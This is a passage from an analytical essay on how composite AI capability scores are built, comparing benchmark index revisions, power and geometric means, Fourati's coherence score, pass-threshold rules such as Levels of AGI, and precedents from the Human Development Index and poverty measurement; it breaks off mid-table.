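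Stricter marking can also create headroom. GDP.pdf has 1,275 marking criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about a third of the tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, Astra scores 68.5% when Artificial Analysis awards partial credit, but it completes every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the workflows. The stricter score measures only how often the work is flawless, so it doesn't show how much of the work the model gets done.

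When an index replaces some of its tests, its old and new scores are no longer comparable. The top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. When version 5 came out that October, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Comparing only the top scores from the end of 2025 and October 2026 would make it look as if AI had got worse.

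GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis' index fell from 61 to 53 within days of its launch. Willison (2026) quoted the score of 61 on 3 September 2026, when the index was at version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported the score of 53 on 9 September, using version 4.3. The index's tests had changed in two steps between those dates.

Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the leading models had saturated. It added AA-Briefcase with a weight of 15% and GDP.pdf with 10%, and reduced the weights of some other tests. Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so it earned 3.3 of the 10 available points. At its previous average of 61%, it would have earned 6.1. The 2.8-point difference accounts for over a third of the 8 points it lost.

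Version 4.3 then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 89% on the old terminal test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, but scored 49% on the new one. The terminal test has a weight of 10%, so that change alone lowered Opus 5's composite score by four points.

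Changing the tests also changed the gaps between the models. The table compares four models on both versions.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

On the older version of the index, Astra tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed Fable 5.1 by five points. On the newer one, it led Sol by six and tied with Fable 5.1, so whether Astra looked like an advance on Sol depended on which version a reader saw. The newer tests are probably better at separating strong models, but they reward a different mix of skills. The tests and weights changed again in version 5, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Astra a score of 57.

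Small revisions also change scores. In August 2026, version 4.1.1 updated a banking test and introduced newer AI models to grade some of the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. A difference of a point or two between scores from different versions may therefore be due entirely to the revision rather than the models being tested.

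Artificial Analysis had held back larger changes to keep the index stable while developers released major models, but decided in September that frontier models were improving too fast to wait. Scores from an index that rarely changes are easier to compare over time, but the index saturates sooner. Raschka, who publishes a gallery of model scores, handles the changes by recording the date of each download and checking the index version before he updates a score.

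### Linking old and new versions

Statistical offices have a similar problem with price indices, because shops stop selling old goods and start selling new ones. A common solution is to price both the old and the new basket in the same month and rescale the new index so that the two meet:

linked index = new index × (old index in the shared month / new index in the shared month)

If the old index stands at 120 in that month and the new one at 100, the factor is 1.2. When the new index later reaches 105, the linked index is 126.

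The same method gives inconsistent answers for the Intelligence Index. Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 61 on the older version 4.1.1, so its factor for converting new scores to old ones is 61/53, or 1.15. Sol scored 47 and 61, so its factor is 61/47, or 1.30. A later model's score of 60 on version 4.3 would convert to 69 with Astra's factor and 78 with Sol's. A score of 80 would convert to 104 with Sol's factor, above the older index's maximum. Averaging the two factors would only hide the disagreement.

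Test scores are harder to link than prices because ratios between scores have no clear meaning. A score of 60 doesn't represent twice the ability of a score of 30. The old and new tests also measure partly different abilities, so no single conversion between their scores can be right for every model.

Comparing only the tests that two versions share isn't a good solution either, since those tests are older on average and more likely to be close to saturation. Matched-model price indexes have a related problem. They track each product's price only while it is on sale, so they miss improvements that arrive with new products. Zhu found that such methods showed AI prices falling by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that adjusted for the capability of the models on sale fell by about 40% a year, although with a wide margin of error.

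A more promising approach is to use the shared tests as anchors, estimate their difficulty, and place the other tests on the same scale. Along with version 5, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index that puts models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. Its design follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no fixed ceiling.

A linked scale can rank models reliably and still give badly wrong distances between them. On Zhu's scale, ten anchor benchmarks connect the older and newer models. Each has at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and still separates the later models. Six of the ten showed signs that developers may have trained models on the test questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But it changed the distances between models so much that, under two of three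 ways of handling measurement error, most of the estimated fall in prices disappeared.

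## Averages that penalise weak areas

An additive score lets Uneven's two perfect scores make up for its zero, while the minimum gives them no credit at all. A builder who wants something in between can use a power mean, an average with an adjustable exponent p. For n positive scores x₁ to xₙ, it is

Mₚ = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, because x^p is then roughly 1 + p·log x and the formula in effect averages logarithms. As p falls towards minus infinity, the term for the lowest score outgrows the others, and the result approaches that score.

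### How the exponent sets the penalty

Differentiating the formula shows how much the composite score rises when area i gains a little:

dMₚ/dxᵢ = (1/n) · (Mₚ/xᵢ)^(1−p)

For any one system, n and Mₚ are the same in every area, so the credit for one more point is proportional to xᵢ^(p−1). A point gained at a score of 10 therefore counts nine times as much as a point gained at 90 under the geometric mean, and 81 times as much under the harmonic mean.

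| Exponent p | Average | Value of a point at 10 relative to one at 90 | Elasticity of substitution | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 1 | infinite | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | – | 3 | 2 | 60 | 43 |
| 0 | geometric | 9 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| −1 | harmonic | 81 | 0.5 | 60 | 0 |
| −∞ | minimum | only the lowest score counts | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Economists use the same formula to describe production from several inputs. They measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−p). For capability scores, a gain in one area offsets a small loss in another at a certain rate, such as two points of mathematics for one of memory. If the ratio between the two scores doubles, this rate stays the same under the arithmetic mean, doubles under the geometric mean and quadruples under the harmonic mean.

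The choice of exponent hardly matters for a fairly even profile. When the scores are close together,

Mₚ ≈ mean − (1−p) · variance / (2 · mean)

For scores of 50 and 70, the geometric mean is 59.2 and the arithmetic mean is 60. The two means differ substantially only when scores vary widely across areas, as they do for current AI systems.

### Fourati's coherence score

Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies power means to the ten area scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati argues that general intelligence needs "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate competence in every essential area and no catastrophic failure in any. Fourati's main reason is that abilities depend on each other. In people, limited working memory can hold back reasoning and learning, and in complex machines the weakest component can limit the whole.

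Fourati also points out that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the correlation describes how abilities vary from person to person, not how they combine within one mind. Where abilities rise and fall together, profiles are also fairly even, so all the power means give nearly the same score.

No single exponent satisfies Fourati. The minimum doesn't move until the weakest area improves, the harmonic mean is almost as unresponsive, and the arithmetic mean is too lenient. The coherence score therefore averages the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1:

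C = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The geometric and harmonic means become zero if any score is zero. To prevent this, Fourati raises every score below 0.000001 to that value, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

GPT-4 scores 27% on the arithmetic mean but only 7% on the coherence score. GPT-5 scores 58% and 24%. The 58% is its total in the earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. GPT-5's power mean is 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and practically zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1.

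Fourati then tries the method on 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest coherence score of the four models compared, at 67%. None of the four scored zero on any benchmark, so the floor constant doesn't affect these scores.

In Fourati's published table, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% to 57%) but a lower geometric mean (40% to 42%), though Fourati doesn't point this out. The reversal comes mainly from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Sonnet 36.2%. If GPT-5.1 had matched Sonnet on that test, its geometric mean would have been 46%. The penalty is fair for a buyer who wants an agent to operate a desktop computer, but it makes little sense for one who wants a mathematics tutor.

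Fourati warns that such a percentage can't measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability. None of these 17 tests covers memory from one session to the next, so Gemini 3 Pro's 67% can't be compared with GPT-5's 24%, although both are coherence scores.

### The price of a zero

GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage greatly lowers its geometric mean, by an amount that depends on the floor constant. The figures below are calculations from GPT-5's current area scores, which average 57, not results that Fourati published.

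| Floor constant | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.000001 (Fourati's choice) | 15% | 23% |
| 0.000000000001 | 4% | 22% |

With one zero among ten scores, the geometric mean is proportional to the tenth root of the floor constant, so making the floor a thousand times smaller halves the mean. The mean also depends on the scale of the scores. If they ran from 0 to 100 and the floor stayed at 0.000001, the floor would be a hundred times smaller relative to full marks, and the geometric mean would be 10%.

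The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor. Lowering the floor further barely changes GPT-5's score, because nearly all of it already comes from positive exponents, but raising the floor to 0.01 still adds 13 points.

Fourati sensibly describes the floor as the lowest detectable ability, but no practical memory test can detect an ability of one in a million. If a system fails all 20 of a set of independent memory tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5's success rate on such tasks were 14%, its geometric mean would be 50%.

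Fourati simulates a future model that scores 30 on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5, to show that a modest improvement in the weakest area can greatly raise coherence. The table adds an intermediate step, in which a grader awards one of the ten points available for memory storage, to show how much the result depends on the first few marks.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
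|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 10 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 30 | 60% | 54% | 54% |

About four-fifths of the rise in the coherence score comes from the first point. Most of these points depend on a grader's judgement, so one grader's decision about one kind of task could double GPT-5's coherence score, even though it would raise the AGI score only from 57% to 58%.

A builder also has to decide at what level to apply the penalty. Fourati shows that it could also apply within each area. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70% to 19%, using the weights of Hendrycks and colleagues. Some of this fall comes from half marks for induction, but most comes from a zero on a card-sorting task worth one point of the AGI score. With a floor of 0.01, the reasoning score would be 48%. Fourati takes the collapse within several areas as evidence that even the 24% is too generous. It could equally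 be a reason to distrust the geometric mean when each component is a single pass-or-fail task.

### An index that keeps its zeros

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes the AAI-Index, a weighted geometric mean of ten scores: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of beliefs and economic output. Most have a weight of 1, but self-revision has 1.5 and physical action 0.5. The index has no floor constant, so if any score with a positive weight is zero, the whole index is zero. Chojecki lists this among its intended properties.

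The definitions of the two lowest levels on Chojecki's scale, fixed automation and simple language-model agents, set self-revision at zero. Under the rule, every system on these levels therefore has an index of zero, however well it plans or uses tools.

A zero on this index also doesn't always mean that an ability is absent. Each axis starts at a baseline, such as the performance of a well-tuned language model, and anything at or below the baseline counts as zero. For software without a body, Chojecki sets the weight of physical action to zero, which removes it from the product of the scores; otherwise every chatbot's overall score would be zero.

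Chojecki uses the same formula more convincingly within the score for robots. It takes the geometric mean of a robot's success rate, its safety score and the agreement between its performance in simulation and in reality. One critical incident, such as a severe injury, sets the safety score to zero, which makes the mean zero too. Someone designing a score who wants that outcome doesn't need a floor constant, because the zero represents an incident that no success rate should offset.

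### Which exponents to average

The interval from −1 to 1 is symmetrical around the geometric mean, which Fourati considers a "sweet spot", but the argument from bottlenecks doesn't require these limits. The choice of limits greatly affects the score when a profile contains a zero. On GPT-5's current scores and with Fourati's floor, averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 gives 45%, averaging from −1 to 0 gives 1%, and averaging from −2 to 1 gives 16%.

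Averaging over a range of exponents with equal weight is still a decision about how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Half of Fourati's interval covers elasticities from 0.5 to 1, and the other half covers those from 1 to infinity. A builder who instead weighted elasticities evenly over some range would get a different score for the same profile.

To support the coherence score, Fourati compares it with outside benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and another version of GPT-5 about 10%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is likewise close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning test.

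The match is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things on different scales. GPT-5.1's scores in Fourati's benchmark table range from 1% to 94%, so someone looking for a benchmark to match a particular composite could probably find one. Gemini 3 Pro's coherence score in the same paper is also 67%, more than twice its 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, although the coherence score comes from a different list of tests.

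The match is less likely to hold for newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to OpenAI's results table of September 2026. A system with full marks everywhere except for a zero in memory storage would have a coherence score of 38%, so if Astra can't store new memories, its coherence score must be far below its ARC-AGI-2 result. Solving visual puzzles doesn't require remembering a conversation from two days ago, so there was little reason to expect the two scores to move together.

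### Can strengths replace weaknesses?

The right exponent depends on how far an AI system can use one ability in place of another. Hendrycks and colleagues think today's substitutes are poor. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to work around a serious weakness and so looks more general than it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is the long context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. A user can paste in a whole codebase or months of notes, so the model appears to remember them. They object that relying on the window this way is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They suggest that a real memory might instead be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

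Search tools are their other example. A model that looks facts up makes fewer false statements, but in their view the search hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experiences that it can update. A search engine may help with recalling public facts, but it can't supply a particular user's preferences.

One could reply that a successful workaround is itself a capability. People keep diaries and look things up, and employers usually care whether a project gets finished, not whether the employee remembered every detail unaided. It is also hard to say which aids should count as contortions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which lets the model write out its reasoning before answering some questions. That could also count as using a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic.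 An aid's cost doesn't settle whether it is a contortion, because training a large model is also enormously expensive.

Both sides have a point. A grader could settle much of the disagreement by rerunning Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests with the system's usual notes and search switched on. If the system failed, the workaround would be as brittle as they claim. If it passed, a user would have little reason to treat its memory score as zero.

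This decision about tools affects the composite more than the choice of exponent does. With GPT-5's memory storage score at 30, every power mean from the harmonic to the arithmetic falls between 49% and 60%. With the score at zero and Fourati's floor applied, the same means range from nearly 0% to 57%.

### Weak links in economics

Economists have studied the same question in factories and whole economies. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and the quality of each task, qᵢ, is between 0 and 1. Expected output is proportional to the product of the qualities:

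output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If expected output is proportional to the product of the task qualities, ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 each yield 90% of the maximum output, while ten at 0.90 yield only 35%. The geometric mean of n task qualities is the nth root of their product, so it ranks systems in the same order as their expected output. This is probably the best argument for using it, and it holds when every task has to succeed and nobody can repair a failure later.

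Charles Jones uses a power mean with a low elasticity of substitution in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011) to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. If factories can't easily replace electricity, an unreliable supply holds back all of them. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply similar reasoning to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, even if machines become extremely good at the rest.

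This work supports Fourati's general idea that weak components can limit a whole system, but it doesn't give an exponent for the ten areas of the AGI score. Elasticities depend on the work and on how people organise it. In a team, a person can keep track of a project's history while the AI writes the code, so the AI's lack of memory matters much less than it would if the AI worked alone. Substitution also tends to get easier over time as firms redesign their work around what a machine can't do.

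The weak-link argument also applies only to areas that the task needs, but a geometric mean treats all ten areas as essential. GPT-5 scores 30 in speed and 70 in reasoning, so another point in speed would raise its mean 2.3 times as much as another point in reasoning. Speed includes reaction times and how fast a system can move a mouse pointer, and these are unlikely to limit GPT-5's general intelligence more than its reasoning does.

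### The precedent of the Human Development Index

A well-known index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, and the dispute that followed is a useful guide to what can go wrong. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income, each on a common scale. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the two formulas:

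old HDI = (life + schooling + income) / 3

new HDI = (life × schooling × income)^(1/3)

Easterly and Freschi (2010), in *The First Law of Development Stats*, complained that the new HDI formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez (2010), replying in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* on behalf of the office that produces the index, argued that the relevant question is whether the changes make sense, not which region they favour. A follow-up post, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), held the data constant and changed only the formula. Countries with low HDIs fell considerably, and a disproportionate number of them were in sub-Saharan Africa.

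The approximation given earlier helps to explain why. The penalty is roughly the variance divided by twice the mean, so the same spread lowers a country's result more when its scores are low. A hypothetical poor country with 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.3 for schooling and 0.2 for income falls from 0.33 to 0.31, while a rich one with 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 stays at 0.92.

Rodríguez is right that an unwelcome result doesn't refute a formula. Ravallion (2012) raises a more serious objection in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, about the rates at which the index trades one achievement for another. In the invented poor country, the arithmetic mean gives the same credit for an extra 0.01 in life expectancy as for an extra 0.01 in income. Under the geometric mean, the gain in income counts two and a half times as much, because income starts from 0.2 and life expectancy from 0.5. The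 change was meant to protect the weakest dimension, but it therefore also made longer lives count for less in poor countries relative to rich ones. Ravallion adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

These trade-offs imply a monetary value for a year of life. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that this value can be calculated as the extra income that would keep a country's HDI constant if its people lived a year less. Earlier critics had found it oddly low in poor countries, and the 2010 formula lowered it further. The annual reports had never explicitly discussed these trade-offs.

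Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi argued in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011) that the HDI describes what people are able to do and be. They said it is not a welfare function for governments to maximise, so critics shouldn't read its trade-offs as prices for human lives. This is a fair defence of an index that only describes, but it is less convincing once a government uses the index to choose between a clinic and a road. One choice then raises the score more than the other, whatever the index's builders intended.

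Replacing the formula wouldn't necessarily help. In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) compared the HDI with an alternative index proposed by Ravallion. Ravallion's index had more sensible trade-offs, but the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. Zambrano traced each problem to assumptions behind the two formulas and showed how to build an index without those assumptions.

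Anyone who proposes a geometric AGI score should expect the same scrutiny. They have to defend the particular exchange rates the formula produces, such as 2.3 points of reasoning for one point of speed, as well as the principle that strong areas shouldn't fully offset weak ones.

### When the penalty is too small

Power means respond to the ratio between scores, so they hardly react to a failure when all scores are high. Reynolds describes an invented law firm that tests an AI research assistant on two kinds of request. After a lawyer's review, one in 200 memos on termination clauses still has a defect, compared with 18 in 200 (9%) on reasonable notice. The firm tolerates a defect rate of 3%.

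As scores, these results are 99.5 and 91. Their arithmetic mean is 95.3, their geometric mean 95.2 and their harmonic mean 95.1. Even the harmonic mean is only 0.2 points below the arithmetic mean, although the assistant has three times the acceptable rate of defects on one kind of request. If the firm required an average of 97, it would also reject the assistant for termination clauses, where its work is good enough. To approve one use and reject the other, the firm has to apply its 3% limit to each separately.

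## Rules that require a minimum in each area

The law firm can approve each use separately, but someone who needs a single verdict on the whole system must also decide how many areas have to pass: all of them (an all-of rule), at least one (any-of), or at least k of the n (k-of-n).

A k-of-n rule gives no extra credit for exceeding a threshold, but it still permits some compensation, because a pass in one area can replace a pass in another. A rule that requires passes in at least three of four areas lets a system fail any one of them, however badly and however important that area is.

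If a rule sets the same threshold for every area and requires a system to pass in k of them, the result depends only on the system's kth highest score. Uneven can meet a threshold of up to 100 in two areas, 40 in three and 0 in all four, while Even can meet 60 in all four. Uneven therefore ranks higher than Even if the rule requires two passes, but lower if it requires three. With ten areas, GPT-5 can meet a threshold of up to 60 if the rule requires five passes, 40 if it requires six to eight, 30 if it requires nine and 0 if it requires all ten.

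### Counting shortfalls in poverty measurement

Economists use a rule of this kind to decide who is poor. A family can have enough income and still lack clean water or schooling, so Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method with two thresholds. As OPHI's *Multidimensional Poverty and the AF method* explains, the first threshold applies to each indicator and determines whether a person falls short on it. The second applies to the weighted count of shortfalls:

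c = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ, and the person is poor if c ≥ q

Here dᵢ is 1 if the person falls short on indicator i and 0 otherwise, the weights add up to 1, and q is the second threshold. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index sets q at one third, so a household counts as poor if it falls short on nutrition and years of schooling (weighted one sixth each), but not if it lacks only electricity and decent sanitation (one eighteenth each).

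The World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes the two extremes of q. A person counts as poor after a single shortfall if q is very low (the union approach), but only after falling short in every area if q is very high (the intersection approach). Because the method counts failures instead of passes, the union approach corresponds to an all-of rule for passing and the intersection approach to an any-of rule. With a line of 50 in each area, Uneven falls short in two of four areas, so its c is 0.5. It would fail with q at 0.25 or 0.5 and pass with q at 0.75.

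Alkire and Foster's index also improves when a poor person gains clean water but remains poor, a change that a pass-or-fail verdict would not show. They calculate the index by multiplying the share of people who are poor by the average deprivation score, c, among them. A builder of AI scores could likewise publish both the verdict and the number of areas in which a system falls short.

*The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* leaves the thresholds and weights to the user and treats them as value judgements. Permanyer and Riffe, in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, also object that counting ignores how shortfalls interact.

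Better weights don't always solve this problem. Suppose a builder wants to fail any system that lacks both memory storage and memory retrieval, or both vision and hearing. A system that lacks only storage and vision should pass, and so should one that lacks only retrieval and hearing. The two failures require the four weights to add up to at least 2q, but the two passes require them to add up to less than 2q, so no set of weights works. The builder would have to write out the rule as "(storage or retrieval) and (vision or hearing)".

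### Levels of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI by thresholds comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) rates AI systems on performance and on generality, which is either narrow or general. A system is "Emerging" if it matches an unskilled person or does somewhat better, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A Competent AGI must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks and may do much better on some.

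Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues propose a k-of-n rule, which requires a system to pass k of n tasks, but they decline to set k. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Elsewhere they write that passing the majority of a suitable benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. The required share matters for systems with uneven abilities. Based on GPT-5's area scores, the highest threshold it can meet is 40 in eight areas, 30 in nine and 0 in ten. They also leave the list of tasks open and offer no benchmark, so anyone who wants to certify a system using the levels must first choose the tasks, the benchmark and the required share.

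"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI as of September 2023. The models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. A September 2025 revision renamed the fourth level, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, so its "not yet achieved" entry for Competent AGI does not cover later models.

Other researchers have since criticised both dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the original scheme recognises only two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the conversion of human percentiles into levels needs more detail. It also notes that the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them and that there is no fixed procedure for changing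 them.

Google DeepMind researchers have moved towards profiles. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes generality as a minimum level across a model's abilities and proposes measuring how far the model's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. This measure can't replace a threshold, because a model that is equally bad at everything counts as perfectly smooth.

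Two months later, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out ten mental faculties, including learning, memory and social cognition, and proposed comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They don't assign an overall level, but they interpret a system's profile using rules that consider every faculty. In their view, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median in all ten should do well in many real settings.

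That second standard is much stricter than it sounds, because few people would meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one person in eleven would be. A system could therefore fail this rule even if its scores were more even across the faculties than most people's.

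### Testing the rules on fifteen models

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of averages and pass rules for AI. Burden and colleagues wrote it as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. To count as general-purpose, a model must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Burden and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model meets those conditions.

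From a list of 14 cognitive abilities, they chose four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues split the second area into comprehension and expression and the fourth into logical and quantitative reasoning, which gives six scores per model. The list leaves out memory, vision, hearing, planning and social interaction, among others. They concede that a different selection could be defensible.

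The tester measures these abilities with ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 test questions. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability each question demands. To measure reasoning at level 3, for example, the tester takes the questions that demand that level, discards any that demand more than level 3 of another ability, and calculates how often the model being tested succeeds. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, which an average of percentages correct doesn't do. But a model with an ability of 4 still fails half of the questions at level 4.

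Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3. Researchers would have to extrapolate the top levels, because checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 participants.

They then calculated three means for 15 language models, the newest from about the start of 2025. The table shows seven of these models. The distilled ones are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1.

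| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | At least 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | yes |
| Distilled R1, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | yes |
| Distilled R1, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | no |
| LLaMA 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | no |
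| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | no |

The choice of mean makes practically no difference. All three means rank the 15 models in the same order. Burden and colleagues varied the threshold from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and at all 17 values, the published means put the same models above the threshold.

The choice of threshold matters much more. Eight models pass at 3.5, five at 3.75, four at 4.0, three at 4.25 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a threshold, but they write that 4.0 seems to pick out the models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But in their table, GPT-4o falls short of 4.0 on every mean, and the highest of their thresholds that it passes is 3.75.

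The mistake weakens the case for 4.0. At that threshold, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters counts as general-purpose and GPT-4o doesn't, which few users would have expected. The list of domains helps explain this result. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from a model trained to reason, and two of the six scores are for reasoning. GPT-4o gets no credit for handling images and speech. Even a suitable test in those formats wouldn't help, because the format rule is an any-of rule, under which a model that works in several formats gets credit for its best one.

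Burden and colleagues also varied how many scores had to reach the threshold, from one to six. When all six had to reach it, the number of qualifying models fell quickly as the threshold rose. Looser rules admitted models with one or two weak areas. They suggest requiring three of four domains as one possible rule, because even the best models have occasional gaps.

A builder who adopts that suggestion should count domains rather than the six scores. A model that passes both halves of comprehension and both halves of reasoning has four passes out of six but covers only two of the four domains.

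### When the choice of formula matters

The three means are close together here but far apart for GPT-5's ten area scores from the AGI score, because those scores are much more uneven. GPT-4o's arithmetic and geometric means differ by 0.03, so by the earlier approximation its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, or 12% of their mean. GPT-5's scores have a standard deviation of 31 points, or 55% of their mean, and one of them is zero.

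Changing the areas removes most of the disagreement about GPT-5:

| Areas included | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, with Fourati's floor | 57% | 15% | 0% |
| All except memory storage | 63% | 58% | 53% |
| Mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The last row comes closest to the domains that Burden and colleagues chose. In those areas, GPT-5's scores look about as even as those of their models, and the choice of formula hardly changes the result. If Burden and colleagues had added a domain in which o1 scored zero, such as remembering a conversation from two days earlier, o1's geometric and harmonic means would have dropped to zero, while its arithmetic mean would have stayed above 4.0.

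The choice of areas determines how much the choice of formula matters. If language models do about equally well in every area on the list, all means give similar results, but if the list includes something they can't do, the result depends heavily on which mean is used. Getting the same result under three different means shows that scores are even across the listed areas, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

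Burden and colleagues recommend the arithmetic mean because it is simple and gives almost the same results as the other means for current models. That is reasonable for the 15 models they tested, but all are language models, so the comparison didn't include a system with scores uneven enough for the means to give clearly different results. A system that was very good at reasoning and very poor at comprehension might pass under the arithmetic mean but fail under the others.

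ADeLe's method of measuring abilities may also make the profiles look more even than they are. The same question can count towards several abilities, and a level 4 reasoning question may also require level 4 comprehension. A model that can't understand the question then loses credit for reasoning too.

### What measurement error does to a pass rule

Every test result contains some error, and an all-of rule gives it many chances to do damage. Suppose that a system is good enough in all ten areas and has a 95% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all ten is

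0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

A rule requiring at least nine passes is far more forgiving. There are ten ways to fail exactly one test, so the chance is

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.91

The more forgiving rule also lets through more systems that should fail. The table adds a second system that is seriously weak in one area. It has a 20% chance of passing that area by luck and a 95% chance of passing each of the other nine.

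| Passes required | Good enough in all ten areas | Seriously weak in one |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | 13% |
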